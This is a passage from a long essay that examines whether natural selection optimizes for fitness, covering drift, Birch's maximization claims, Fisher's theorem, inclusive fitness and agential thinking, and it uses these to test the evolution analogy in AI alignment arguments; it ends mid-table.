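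### From molecules to organs and behaviour

Most neutralists, including Kimura, accepted that selection explains complex organs. An eye needs many parts that work together, and drift does not tend to keep the changes that improve it. Without selection, mutations would gradually ruin an eye, as happened in blind cave fish. Masatoshi Nei was a partial exception, because he came to see mutation as the main force in the evolution of bodies as well as molecules. The fact that most changes in DNA are neutral does not make it likely that eyes or hunger are neutral too.

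Selection can change a trait that depends on many genes even when chance largely determines what happens to each gene. Suppose that 1,000 independent alleles each raise a trait slightly, start at a frequency of 50%, and have an advantage of 0.05%. In a population of 10,000, selection adds about 1.25 percentage points to an allele's frequency over 100 generations, while drift typically moves it by 3.5 points in either direction. More than a third of the alleles will become rarer. But the gains and losses from drift mostly cancel out across 1,000 alleles, so their average frequency rises by 1.25 points, give or take about 0.1. This weakens Gould and Lewontin's suggestion that chance would determine the outcome for behaviour that depends on many genes, since chance may determine which alleles spread but not how the behaviour changes.

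Akbari and colleagues report changes of this kind in polygenic scores, which add up the alleles a person carries, weighted by each allele's association with a trait in people today. Over 10,000 years, the average polygenic score for schizophrenia fell by 0.74 standard deviations, and the average for performance on intelligence tests rose by the same amount. Individual variants with strong links to psychiatric traits did not show an unusual amount of selection, so the trends depend on small changes at hundreds of places in the genome.

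These scores can mislead if the original studies confused the effects of genes with differences in ancestry. To check this, Akbari and colleagues repeated the analysis of years of schooling using genetic associations measured in East Asia and within families. The trend remained, though the evidence from families was weak. To avoid the same problem, Colbran and colleagues tested for selection only outside the populations that supplied the associations. Of the 33 traits they tested outside Europe, only rheumatoid arthritis showed significant directional selection, but their tests had less power there.

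Even if the trends are real, selection cannot have favoured success at school among people who had no schools. Many of the same alleles are associated with a lower risk of diabetes, and the study found no trend in the score for brain volume. Selection may have acted on some other effect of these alleles, so the results are not good evidence about how selection affected human motives. They also cover only the last few hundred generations in one part of the world, while hunger, sexual desire and attachment to children are far older.

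### Which motives drift could have shaped

Kimura's formula gives an idea of how much a motive had to affect reproduction before selection could act on it. Suppose that people have two surviving children on average, and that an allele strengthens some desire and leads to one fewer surviving child for every 10,000 carriers. Its selective disadvantage is 0.005%. In a population of 10,000, it is about a third as likely to reach fixation as a neutral allele, so drift could well spread it. If it led to one fewer surviving child for every 100 carriers, it would have almost no chance of reaching fixation.

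Drift is a poor explanation for any desire that would have noticeably reduced our ancestors' reproduction. It is a better explanation for differences that hardly affected reproduction, such as which of two equally useful tastes a population ended up with. Two populations under the same selection could diverge in this way, much as two training runs with the same objective can produce different networks.

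Chance could also have removed motives that would have served fitness better. If a mutation made people care more directly about their number of descendants and gave them a 1% advantage, it would still have disappeared 98 times out of 100. If such mutations were rare, chance alone could explain why people lack this motive today, just as a developmental limit could.

Drift favours no particular outcome, so it does not contradict Yudkowsky's claim that evolution optimized our ancestors for one thing and nothing else. It does contradict his "very strictly" if the phrase means that every inherited feature spread because of its effect on reproduction. The examples in the argument about AI mostly avoid this problem. A taste for energy-rich food or a desire for sex probably affected our ancestors' reproduction by far more than a few thousandths of a percent, so drift gives little reason to doubt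 that selection shaped them.

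## Whether natural selection maximizes fitness

Limits on variation and genetic drift can both stop selection from producing the fittest organism, but someone who thinks that evolution optimizes for fitness can treat them as interference, like friction on a falling object. Selection can also lower fitness without any interference, in a huge population where every useful variant is present.

Ecologists and population geneticists have long disagreed about whether natural selection maximizes fitness. In a standard textbook, Davies, Krebs and West write that natural selection should design individuals to maximize their fitness. The geneticist A.W.F. Edwards called it misleading to describe evolution as a process that tends to increase fitness. Birch argues in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* that the claim that selection maximizes fitness can mean four different things, and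 that theory alone does not establish it in any of these senses.

### Four claims about maximization

Birch distinguishes the claim that selection maximizes a population's average fitness from the claim that it maximizes each individual's fitness. He also distinguishes claims about the equilibrium at which selection stops from claims about the direction of change under selection. At an equilibrium, allele frequencies no longer change. An equilibrium is stable if a population that starts near it stays near it.

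| | Where selection stops | Which way selection pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness | **MAX-A:** A population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if its mean fitness is at a maximum. | **MAX-B:** Away from equilibrium, selection reliably pushes a population towards higher mean fitness, even if other factors keep it from a maximum. |
| Individual fitness | **MAX-C:** A population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every organism has the phenotype that maximizes its own fitness among the feasible options. | **MAX-D:** Away from equilibrium, selection reliably pushes a population towards the point where every organism has that phenotype, even if other factors keep it from getting there. |

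In a companion article, *Fitness maximization*, Birch extends the two claims about individuals to inclusive fitness and argues that none of the four claims implies any of the others.

MAX-A and MAX-B come from a landscape that the geneticist Sewall Wright described in 1932, in which each location is a set of allele frequencies and the height is the population's mean fitness. On this landscape, selection moves populations uphill and they stop on peaks. These are two separate claims, because a population could move only uphill and still stop partway up a slope.

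MAX-C and MAX-D are closer to economics, where a shopper picks the best basket of goods she can afford. Biologists who use this comparison expect selection to leave a beetle with the phenotype it would have picked if it had compared its options, but they don't suppose that it actually compares them.

### Selection that lowers mean fitness

Suppose animals meet in random pairs, and each cooperates or defects, as its parent did. Two cooperators leave 3 surviving offspring each, and two defectors leave 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector leaves 5 and the cooperator leaves none.

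If *p* is the share of defectors, a defector leaves 5(1 − *p*) + *p* = 5 − 4*p* offspring on average, and a cooperator leaves 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 3*p*. The defector's advantage is 2 − *p*, which is always positive. Mean fitness is *p*(5 − 4*p*) + (1 − *p*)(3 − 3*p*), which simplifies to 3 − *p* − *p*².

| Share of defectors | Offspring per defector | Offspring per cooperator | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
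| Almost 0% | 5.0 | 3.0 | 3.00 |
| 10% | 4.6 | 2.7 | 2.89 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 90% | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.29 |
| Almost 100% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 |

If defectors start at 10% of the population, they make up 99% after eight generations. Mean fitness falls each generation, so MAX-B is false here. MAX-A is also false, because the population stops changing where its mean fitness is lowest. If every fitness value in the example were halved, the population would go from growing by half each generation to shrinking by half, and selection would drive it towards extinction.

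The claims about individuals hold up better. Once everyone defects, an animal that cooperated would leave no offspring instead of one, so each animal is doing the best it can given what the others do. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. It fits MAX-C if "maximizes its own fitness" means "given how everyone else behaves". Mean fitness rose in the earlier example of variants A and B because each variant's fitness didn't depend on how common it was.

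### A maximum that most individuals miss

With sexual reproduction, the opposite can happen. People with one copy of the sickle-cell allele resist malaria, while people with two copies have sickle-cell anaemia. Suppose that in a region with malaria, people with no copies have a fitness of 0.9, people with one copy 1, and people with two copies 0.2.

The sickle-cell allele spreads while it is rare, because nearly all its carriers have one copy. As it becomes more common, more children inherit two. The frequencies stop changing when the allele makes up one ninth of the copies of the gene, because then both alleles do equally well on average:

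- The ordinary allele: 8/9 × 0.9 + 1/9 × 1 = 0.911
- The sickle-cell allele: 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 0.2 = 0.911

With random mating, about 79% of people then have no copies, 20% have one and 1% have two. Mean fitness is 0.911, and any other allele frequency would make it lower, so MAX-A is true in this case. But 80% of people lack the best genotype, so MAX-C is false.

Selection also does not reliably push towards the best phenotype. If everyone started with one copy of the sickle-cell allele, everyone would have a fitness of 1. A quarter of their children would have no copies and a quarter would have two, so mean fitness would drop to 0.775. Selection would then make the allele rarer, which raises mean fitness but reduces the share of people with one copy, the best genotype.

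According to Birch, geneticists have proved that mean fitness rises and stops at a maximum if only one gene affects fitness, mating is random, genotypes differ only in survival, and no genotype's fitness depends on how common it is. The proof fails if any of these conditions is not met.

### Several genes, and equilibria at the bottom of a valley

Most traits depend on more than one gene. In 1964 the statistician P.A.P. Moran built a two-gene model in which mean fitness falls over time and the population reaches equilibrium far from any fitness peak. He concluded that Wright's landscape did not exist. Warren Ewens and Samuel Karlin later found similar results.

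A simpler case shows how this can happen. Suppose each organism carries one copy of each of two genes, and the combinations AB and ab have a fitness of 1 while Ab and aB have a fitness of 0.5. Half the population is AB and half is ab. If mating is random, half the pairs are mixed, and half of the offspring of those pairs inherit one of the bad combinations. A quarter of the next generation therefore has a fitness of 0.5, and the mean falls from 1 to 0.875. Selection favours alleles that did well in the parents, but sex puts them into new combinations in the offspring. Moran's result is stronger, because his population also settles away from a peak.

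Selection can even lead a population to settle at a fitness minimum, where any slightly different variant can spread. If medium-sized seeds are the most common food for a bird population, selection favours medium beaks until nearly every bird has one. Competition for medium seeds is then so severe that a bird with a slightly larger or smaller beak would do better. Biologists call this an evolutionary branching point, because the population may split into a large-beaked group and a small-beaked group. Birch cites work on such points as evidence that fitness minima may play an important part in evolution.

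### The streetcar theory

In 1996 Peter Hammerstein replied on behalf of MAX-C by comparing an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before the end of the line. The temporary stops depend on genetic details, such as the anaemia caused by two copies of the sickle-cell allele. But new mutations can remove these obstacles. An allele that gave resistance to malaria without causing anaemia would have a fitness of 1 in a population whose mean fitness is 0.911, an advantage of nearly 10%, so it would tend to spread and let the population move on. The last stop, which no mutation can disturb, is a Nash equilibrium.

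This gives a version of MAX-C that applies only in the long run. MAX-A still fails, because the population of defectors is already at the last stop and has the lowest mean fitness it could have. The result does not establish MAX-D either, because it describes the last stop without showing that populations usually reach it. Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman point out that selection on a trait has to stay the same throughout the slow passage from one stop to the next. An allele of *TYK2* became more common in ancient Europeans and then less common, which suggests that selection on some human genes did not stay the same for even 10,000 years.

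Birch adds that the reply depends on mutation as well as selection. A population can escape a temporary stop only if the right mutation arises, so the theory does not show that selection itself tends to maximize anything.

### The Price equation

The geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that describes how the average of any trait changes between generations:

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*)/w̄ + E(*w*Δ*z*)/w̄

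Here *z* is an individual's value for the trait, *w* is its number of offspring, and a bar marks an average over the population. The covariance Cov(*w*, *z*) is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. In the last term, Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between a parent and its offspring, and E is an average over all parents. The equation separates the effect of unequal reproduction from the effect of offspring not matching their parents.

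The earlier population has 900 carriers of variant A, with 3 offspring each, and 100 carriers of variant B, with 4 each. If *z* is 1 for carriers of B and 0 for carriers of A, its average is B's share. The covariance is the average of *w* times *z* minus the product of their averages, or 0.4 − 3.1 × 0.1 = 0.09. Dividing by the mean fitness of 3.1 gives 0.029, so B's share rises from 10% to 12.9%. If 1% of B's offspring mutated into A, the last term would be −0.0013, and B's share would rise to only 12.8%.

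The trait can also be fitness itself. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, which can't be negative, so the first term can only raise mean fitness or leave it unchanged. In the example, the variance is 0.09, and mean fitness rises from 3.10 to 3.13. But the last term can be negative and large enough to outweigh the first, so that mean fitness falls.

### Fisher's fundamental theorem

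R.A. Fisher, one of the founders of population genetics, had published a similar result in 1930 and compared it to the second law of thermodynamics. His "fundamental theorem of natural selection" holds that the rate of increase in fitness equals the genetic variance in fitness.

Fisher used "genetic variance" to mean the additive genetic variance, which is only part of the variance in fitness. For a gene with two alleles, fitness can be plotted against the number of copies of one allele that a person has (zero, one or two). A straight line is then fitted to the points, with common genotypes given more weight. The slope is the average effect on fitness of swapping one allele for the other, and the additive genetic variance is the variance that the line accounts for. At the sickle-cell equilibrium, the line is flat. People still differ greatly in fitness, but the additive variance is zero,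 so the theorem gives no increase in fitness.

For about forty years, most readers took the theorem to be about the total change in mean fitness. On that reading it seemed to prove MAX-B, since a variance is never negative. Geneticists then found cases in which mean fitness falls, and concluded that the theorem was at best approximately true. Fisher had called the theorem exact, and he objected to reading it this way. Frank (2011), in *Wright’s adaptive landscape versus Fisher’s fundamental theorem*, quotes his protest that he had never written about mean fitness "and its relationships". Fisher had also constructed his own example of falling mean fitness.

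In 1972 Price proposed a different interpretation of the theorem, which Ewens developed in 1989. In this interpretation, the theorem describes only the part of the change in mean fitness that would occur if allele frequencies shifted but each allele kept its present average effect. When generations don't overlap, this partial change equals the additive genetic variance in fitness divided by mean fitness. Geneticists now accept that the theorem is exactly true under this interpretation.

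The population of cooperators and defectors shows how much the partial and total changes can differ. With 10% defectors, mean fitness is 2.89. One round of selection raises their share to 15.9%. If each type still left as many offspring as before, 4.6 for defectors and 2.7 for cooperators, mean fitness would now be 3.00. This rise of 0.11 is the partial change, and it equals the variance in fitness (0.325) divided by 2.89. But with more defectors around, both types leave fewer offspring than before, which lowers mean fitness by 0.19, so the total change is a fall from 2.89 to 2.82.

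Fisher called such losses a deterioration of the environment, which for him included competitors and other genes as well as the weather. Frank emphasizes that Fisher expected them to cancel most of the gains, since no population can grow or shrink forever. Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, recovers Fisher's formula for the total change in mean fitness from the 1930 book. In this formula, mean fitness *M* is a growth rate that changes at the rate *W* − *D* − *M*/*C*, where *W* is the additive genetic variance, *D* is the deterioration of the environment, and *M*/*C* represents crowding. If *W* and *D* are equal, growth settles at zero no matter how strong selection is.

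### Is the partial change due to selection?

If the partial change is the part that selection causes, selection always pushes mean fitness upwards, and MAX-B is true. Grafen (2018) defends this view in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*. He argues that selection acts on the fitness differences that exist at a given moment, and that later changes in everyone's fitness should not count because Darwin's process has no foresight.

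He also compares random mating with self-fertilization in a population of three genotypes, which have fitnesses of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9 and start at 20%, 40% and 40% of the population. Mean fitness rises by 0.007 in the first generation with random mating, but by 0.022 with self-fertilization. Each genotype survives and reproduces at the same rate in both cases, so selection should be equally strong, and the partial change is 0.011 in both. The rest of the change in mean fitness depends on how mating distributes the alleles among the offspring.

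This is a good reason not to credit selection with the total change. Birch accepts the arithmetic but denies that what Fisher left out is independent of selection. The defectors' neighbours do worse because selection made defectors more common, so leaving out that effect leaves out something selection did. The philosopher Samir Okasha suggested a compromise, in which the partial change is the effect of selection in a constant environment. Birch replies that the other genes in the population must then count as part of the environment, and selection can't change gene frequencies while keeping them constant. In a later article, he compares selection to someone who pushes the population uphill with one hand and reshapes the landscape with the other.

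The two sides agree on the total change in mean fitness but disagree about what to call one part of it. Determining whether evolution left organisms with higher fitness requires the total. *Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem* concludes that the theorem supports only a weak sense in which selection optimizes. Grafen's 2020 paper qualifies his own side's case, because in its model, selection against extreme values of a trait raises mean fitness in a way that Fisher's partial change does not include.

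### Formal Darwinism

In his larger project, Formal Darwinism, Grafen tries to justify treating individuals as maximizers. He connects the Price equation to the mathematics economists use for choosing the best option from a set. Here the options are the feasible phenotypes, and the quantity to maximize is an individual's expected fitness relative to the population's average.

Two terms join the mathematics of genes to that of choice. There is "scope for selection" if some heritable score, real or imaginary, would change its average in the next generation. There is "potential for positive selection" if selection would favour some feasible phenotype that an organism might have. Grafen proved four links:

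- If every individual has the best feasible phenotype, there is neither scope nor potential.
- If all individuals fall short by the same amount, there is potential but no scope.
- If individuals differ in fitness, there is scope, and the change in each gene's frequency equals its covariance with relative fitness.
- If there is neither scope nor potential, every individual has the best feasible phenotype.

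The proofs assume that there is no mutation, that inheritance does not favor one allele over another, and that all individuals face the same problem. Grafen's 2002 version also excluded social interactions. He included them in 2006 by replacing individual fitness with inclusive fitness, but he still assumed that a phenotype's fitness does not depend on how common it is.

Birch argues that the links do not prove MAX-C, because a lack of scope and potential is not the same as a stable equilibrium. At the sickle-cell equilibrium, allele frequencies have stopped changing, but there is still both scope and potential, because people differ in fitness and selection would favour resistance without anaemia. In a population where everyone has one copy of the sickle-cell allele, there is neither scope nor potential, but the next generation will be very different. Grafen himself discussed these cases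 and admitted that they cast doubt on the links' value.

In his companion article, Birch is more sympathetic and allows that Grafen, like Hammerstein, may have defined a special kind of equilibrium at which MAX-C is true. But the links don't show that populations tend to reach it. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, each of three variants beats one rival and loses to the other, so a population can cycle through them forever without anyone's phenotype improving. All four links can hold in that population as well as in one that steadily improves, so they don't support MAX-D.

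### Do organisms maximize inclusive fitness?

Stuart West and Andy Gardner argued in 2013 that inclusive fitness is the quantity organisms should appear designed to maximize. Benjamin Allen, Martin Nowak and E.O. Wilson disputed such claims the same year, arguing that inclusive fitness exists for only a small subset of evolutionary processes and that evolution has no universal design principle.

Much of the disagreement concerns whether the effects of social behaviour add up. Suppose a chick has a 40% risk of dying, and each helper halves the risk. One helper saves 20 chicks in 100, but two save only 30 rather than 40. To calculate each helper's inclusive fitness, a biologist has to divide the 30 between them, and the definition doesn't specify how. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, write that when effects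 don't add up, predicting which genes will spread also requires knowing how common they already are.

Counting each individual's actual offspring, including those it owes to help from others, predicts the spread of genes in a wider range of models than inclusive fitness does. But Levin and Grafen argue that an animal's behaviour can't appear designed to maximize this number, because the animal can't change its partners' genes. Inclusive fitness counts the animal's own effects on itself and its relatives, which it does control. They therefore defend inclusive fitness as a guide for research, while accepting that it has no fully general proof.

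Laurent Lehmann and François Rousset reached a different conclusion in 2014. They found that one can define a quantity for individuals to maximize even when effects aren't additive, but this quantity is no longer fitness, which makes the comparison with a maximizing agent unattractive. Levin and Grafen (2021), in *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness*, reanalysed models in which others had failed to find inclusive fitness maximization. They found it by reinterpreting Hamilton's definition and assuming that individuals can mix phenotypes, adopting each with some probability. This makes the claim true in more cases, but with an added assumption.

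A newer dispute concerns the offspring that Hamilton's definition leaves out because others helped to produce them. Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions considered a species that breeds in pairs, in which one member can raise two offspring only if the other helps. If the definition removes all offspring that depend on help, the breeder's inclusive fitness is zero, and both offspring count towards the helper's. Every animal should then prefer to help, which is plainly wrong. Fromhage and Jennions proposed "folk inclusive fitness", which adds the effects of others back in.

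Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, reply that Hamilton's definition removes only effects that differ from the population's average. If every breeder in the species has a helper, both of the breeder's offspring count. They argue that inclusive fitness, used this way, agrees with population genetics in the cases where it had supposedly failed, and that the folk version counts some offspring twice. They still call the idea that organisms appear designed to maximize fitness a very useful approximation.

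Their own example of dispersal shows how different this is from raising mean fitness. Offspring can stay where they were born and compete with relatives, or risk death by moving to another group. When almost all of them stay, selection favours moving if the risk of death is lower than the relatedness among those who stay, because even a mover that dies leaves more room for its relatives. The number of adult places is fixed, so each parent leaves exactly one surviving offspring on average, however many young die while moving. Selection therefore changes behaviour by favouring individuals with higher inclusive fitness, without changing mean fitness.

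### The version the objective premise needs

Of Birch's four claims, MAX-D is the closest to the premise that evolution optimized humans for inclusive fitness. Applied to our ancestors, with inclusive fitness as the measure, MAX-D is the claim that selection reliably pushed them towards the feasible phenotype that maximized inclusive fitness, including the feasible motives that did so. MAX-A and MAX-B don't fit because the premise is about individuals. MAX-D fits better than MAX-C because the premise describes a history of improvement rather than its endpoint.

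Of the four claims, this one gets little support from the theories above. Fisher's theorem is about mean fitness, Hammerstein describes only the endpoint of evolution, and Grafen's links don't establish whether populations improve over time. Birch thinks that biologists should stop looking for a universal principle and instead find the conditions under which selection maximizes fitness, then check whether a given trait evolved under them. He grants that some traits come close to the best feasible option, which is evidence that the conditions were met in those cases.

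The conditions for selection to maximize fitness may well have been met for hunger. Animals have always needed food, so selection had plenty of time to overcome genetic obstacles, and a starving animal benefits from eating regardless of what its neighbours want. Motives such as generosity, revenge and the wish for high status are harder cases, because their effect on reproduction depends on how other people behave. A generous person may do well among generous people and badly among cheats. Yudkowsky's description of reproductive fitness as an outer loss function seems to require a fixed ranking of motives by fitness, and there is no such ranking when their effects depend on other people's behaviour.

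Even where MAX-D is true, it applies only to feasible options. If caring about fitness itself was not one of them, a population that wanted food, sex and children could have had the best feasible motives. Those motives could also leave everyone with fewer offspring than other motives would have, just as defection did. A low average number of children therefore does not by itself show that people's motives differ from the ones selection favoured.

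## Whether natural selection has a target or a goal

Even if selection always drove organisms towards higher fitness, fitness would not have to be its goal, just as a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley is not trying to get there. The argument about AI compares evolution with developers, who do have goals, so it matters whether anything in natural selection corresponds to those goals.

Charles Darwin took the word "selection" from breeders, who choose which animals to mate. Critics complained that he wrote about natural selection as if it were an active power or a god. In later editions of *On the Origin of Species*, he conceded that it is "a false term" if taken literally. But he pointed out that chemists spoke of "elective affinities" although an acid does not choose the base it combines with, and that nobody objected when writers said gravity rules the planets. He used "nature" to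 mean only the combined effect of many natural laws. Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently, still thought the metaphor misled readers. In 1866 he urged Darwin to write "survival of the fittest" instead, and Darwin adopted the phrase alongside his own.

Darwin's defence works as long as a writer can replace the metaphor with a literal statement. "Selection favoured long legs" can become "wolves with long legs left more young because their legs helped them catch prey". "Evolution optimized humans for fitness" is harder to restate literally without losing the comparison with a developer's objective.

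### Selection of objects and selection for properties

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober used a child's toy to show how a process without a mind can select for one property and not another. The toy is a closed tube containing balls of several sizes, with a different colour for each size. Discs inside the tube have holes, which are smaller in the lower discs. When a child shakes the tube, only the smallest balls, which are green, reach the bottom.

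Sober calls this selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size. Painting the small balls red would not change where they ended up, but making them larger would. "Selection of" describes what the process leaves behind, and "selection for" describes the property that caused the result. In biology, there is selection for a trait if having that trait causes organisms to reproduce more. If the trait merely accompanies another trait that has this effect, there is only selection of it.

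Biologists need this distinction because one gene often affects several traits and genes close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together. For example, the mice that researchers bred for body size also evolved larger brains, without any selection for large brains.

Selection for a property does not require anyone to want it. The toy has no preference for small balls. The historian Robert Richards made a similar point about hospitals, where heavy use of antibiotics selects for resistant bacteria even though the staff want the opposite.

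### Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's argument

*What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, argues that the theory of natural selection can't support this distinction. Both are atheists who accept that species share common ancestors, but they doubt that natural selection explains how species changed. Their argument concerns traits that always occur together. A polar bear, for example, is white and matches its surroundings. Where snow covers everything, any bear with one trait has the other, so the same bears survive whichever trait we say selection favored.

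Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, sets out the argument as four premises and a conclusion:

1. If there is selection for trait T but not for trait T\*, which always accompanies it, certain claims about what would otherwise have happened must be true. For instance, if the traits had occurred separately, T would have spread and T\* would not.
2. Such claims can be true only if natural selection has a mind or there are laws about which traits selection favours.
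3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no such laws.
5. So there is never selection for only one of two traits that always occur together.

The second premise relies on a contrast with breeding. If sheep bred for better wool also develop floppy ears, we can ask the breeder which trait they were selecting for, but natural selection has no breeder to ask. A law could also identify the trait selected for, because it would cover cases that never occurred, such as white bears in a brown landscape. But Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini think there are no such laws, since whether a trait helps depends on almost everything else about an animal and its surroundings.

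Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept that one trait can cause reproductive success while another only accompanies it. If whisky with ice makes someone tipsy, they say, that person can find out why by trying the whisky and the ice separately. In replies written for the paperback edition of their book, they call it preposterous to think that science can't find the causes of fitness. They object that the theory of natural selection does not itself distinguish those causes from the traits that accompany them.

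### Which premise fails

Sober accepts the first and third premises. He disputes the fourth, pointing out that the gravitational force on the Earth depends on the Sun, the Moon and everything else with mass, yet there is still a law of gravity. He also thinks biology has many general models of what selection favours. His example is R.A. Fisher's model of the sex ratio, which he had already used in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008) against an earlier version of the argument.

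Suppose a population has 80 males and 20 females, and the next generation will have 100 young. Each has one mother and one father, so females average 5 offspring and males average 1.25. A parent with ten daughters can expect 50 grandchildren, while a parent with ten sons can expect 12.5. If sons and daughters take the same resources to raise and mating is random, there is selection for producing daughters. The same reasoning applies to any population, real or hypothetical, that meets these conditions.

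Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini could object that this is mathematics and not a law of nature. Sober replies that their argument would still have a false premise. The fourth is false if mathematical truths count as laws, and the second is false if they don't, because we can still use the model to work out what would have happened in other circumstances.

Ned Block and Philip Kitcher, reviewing the book in *Boston Review*, argued that causation is enough to distinguish the trait selected for from the traits that accompany it. If dark wings help a moth reproduce and an accompanying trait does not, there is selection for dark wings. Fodor answered with the example of a telephone. By definition, a ringer is something that incoming calls cause to ring, but we still want to know how the calls make it ring. That is a fair question, and biologists can answer it for the moth, because birds hunt by sight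 and eat the moths they notice. The explanation for another species will be different, but this doesn't make the explanation for moths incomplete.

The first premise may not be secure either. According to *Fodor & Piattelli-Palmarini Meet Godfrey-Smith* (2010), Peter Godfrey-Smith, who reviewed the book for the *London Review of Books*, regards it as optional to analyse causes through claims about what would otherwise have happened. But the second premise is the weakest. Sober's toy has no mind, and the sizes of the balls and holes are enough to explain it without a law of selection. Fodor accepted this about the toy but objected that the theory of natural selection specifies no such mechanism. Individual environments do contain such mechanisms, however, including the eyesight of birds, and these make one trait matter and not another.

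A more modest claim by Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini survives. They allow that detailed studies of one trait in one species can sometimes reveal what caused the trait's success, but they doubt that a single theory will cover every case. Most biologists could accept much of this, since they study foraging, sex ratios and cooperation with separate models. But it challenges the objective premise, the claim that evolution optimized humans for inclusive fitness. No single physical or mental property explains the success of wings, immune systems and parental love in the way that small size explains why each ball at the bottom of the toy is there.

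### Organisms and Mother Nature as agents

Biologists nevertheless often write as though organisms, genes or evolution itself had aims. The philosopher Samir Okasha examines this habit in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). Wilson illustrates the habit in a review of the book, using the example of cactus spines. Biologists may describe the cactus as an agent that wants to survive and the spines as its strategy against animals that would eat it, though everyone knows a cactus has no thoughts.

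Okasha distinguishes two types of agential thinking. Type 1 treats something that evolved as an agent, while type 2 treats natural selection itself as the agent, as when people say that Mother Nature chooses the best designs. He accepts type 1 provided the organism has what he calls unity of purpose, meaning its traits evolved because they all contributed to one overall goal, the organism's fitness.

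Some plants do not fully meet this condition. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply it with energy, have their own genes, which these plants pass on through seeds but not through pollen. A mitochondrial gene that stops a plant from making pollen can therefore spread if it leads the plant to make more seeds, even when most of the plant's other genes would leave more copies if the plant made pollen. Okasha thinks we can describe this male sterility as a goal of the mitochondrial genes but not of the plant.

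Wilson finds the condition of unity of purpose too strict if it excludes every conflict, because then hardly any organism would qualify. People are agents even though their motives often conflict. But if unity of purpose is a matter of degree, it is less clear when biologists should switch from describing the organism as the agent to describing its genes that way. For example, worker fire ants with a certain genotype kill queens that lack one of the gene variants the workers carry. A biologist could describe either the variant or the workers as trying to get rid of a rival.

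Okasha thinks type 2 does more harm because it encourages people to see selection as a directed process that leads to ever higher fitness and perfectly adapted organisms. He reviewed the theoretical arguments for fitness maximization and concluded that they do not justify this picture. But *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* (Veit, 2021) cites a defence of type 2 by the philosopher Hannah Rubin.

The objective premise is a type 2 claim because it attributes an objective to evolution. The mismatch premise, that humans do not pursue inclusive fitness, concerns what people want, so it is not agential thinking of either type. To predict people's behaviour, a biologist can treat them as if they were maximizing fitness, but this is not evidence that they want to maximize it or that evolution wanted them to.

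### How useful is agential thinking?

Daniel Dennett defends both types. He argues that we can treat anything as an agent if doing so helps us predict it, an approach he calls the intentional stance. Someone who assumes that a chess computer wants to win can often guess its next move without knowing anything about its circuits. Dennett thinks this kind of predictive success is all that separates real goals from apparent ones, and that the difference between a thermostat and a person is one of complexity.

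*The agent concept is a scientific tool* (Gardner 2019) defends the concept by its usefulness in research. Biologists who study cycles in rabbit populations sometimes treat the number of rabbits as a complex number, with an imaginary part, because this makes the calculations easier. Gardner thinks the agent concept is useful in the same way. People are good at solving problems about agents with goals, and a biologist who models the best possible trait has to specify what the trait is best for. He believes that Fisher's fundamental theorem identifies the individual organism as the agent and maximizing its fitness as the goal. When relatives interact, the goal becomes inclusive fitness. Okasha replied that Gardner had read his own agenda into Fisher.

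Godfrey-Smith called agential thinking "something of a trap" in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). He argued that it can produce useful ideas, but that people find it hard to stop once they start and become reluctant to accept any explanation that doesn't involve a plan. Dennett replied that Godfrey-Smith had given no example of a biologist it had misled.

Veit (2021), in *Agential thinking*, tries to supply some. His main example is an experiment on the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. In a beaker of broth, some mutants produce a glue that holds them together in a mat at the surface, where they get more oxygen. Further mutations produce cells that biologists call "cheats", which benefit from the mat but make no glue. The mat collapses when cheats become too common. Paul Rainey and Ben Kerr suggested in 2010 that the cheats might also act as seeds, since they can swim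 away and start new mats. When Rainey's team tested the idea, groups of bacteria whose life cycle included the cheats had higher fitness than groups from which the researchers had removed them.

Veit argues that the word "cheat" made this possibility harder to see. This is plausible, but the experiment shows only that the cells had a useful role, not why earlier researchers missed it. Veit also considers another explanation, that biologists were right to think of the cells as agents but gave them the wrong goal.

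Even if Dennett and Gardner were entirely right, that would not support the objective premise much. Gardner stresses that biologists can choose an agent and a goal without assuming that any trait has reached its optimum. On his account, a white blood cell that swallows a bacterium can be described either as an agent maximizing its own inclusive fitness or as part of the whole body's response, because both descriptions give the same predictions. If researchers can choose the agent in this way, a goal's usefulness in a model cannot establish what evolution was optimizing.

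### Fitness as a measure of selection

Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI alignment, objects to the premise that fitness is the objective of natural selection. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), he argues that selection favours particular traits at particular times, and that fitness only measures how strongly it does so.

In his example, someone breeds moths to be lighter in colour. One gene affects colour and has a light allele and a dark allele. The breeder starts with 100 moths: 36 have two light alleles, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark alleles. That makes 120 light alleles and 80 dark ones, so the frequency of the light allele is 0.6.

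The breeder mates every moth in the first group, 75% of the second and 50% of the third, which means 36, 36 and 8 moths. Each contributes 100 copies of the gene to the next generation:

| | Light allele | Dark allele |
|---|---|---|
| Copies before | 120 | 80 |
| Copies after | 3,600 + 1,800 = 5,400 | 1,800 + 800 = 2,600 |
| Fitness (copies after ÷ copies before) | 45 | 32.5 |
| Frequency before | 0.6 | 0.4 |
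| Frequency after | 0.675 | 0.325 |

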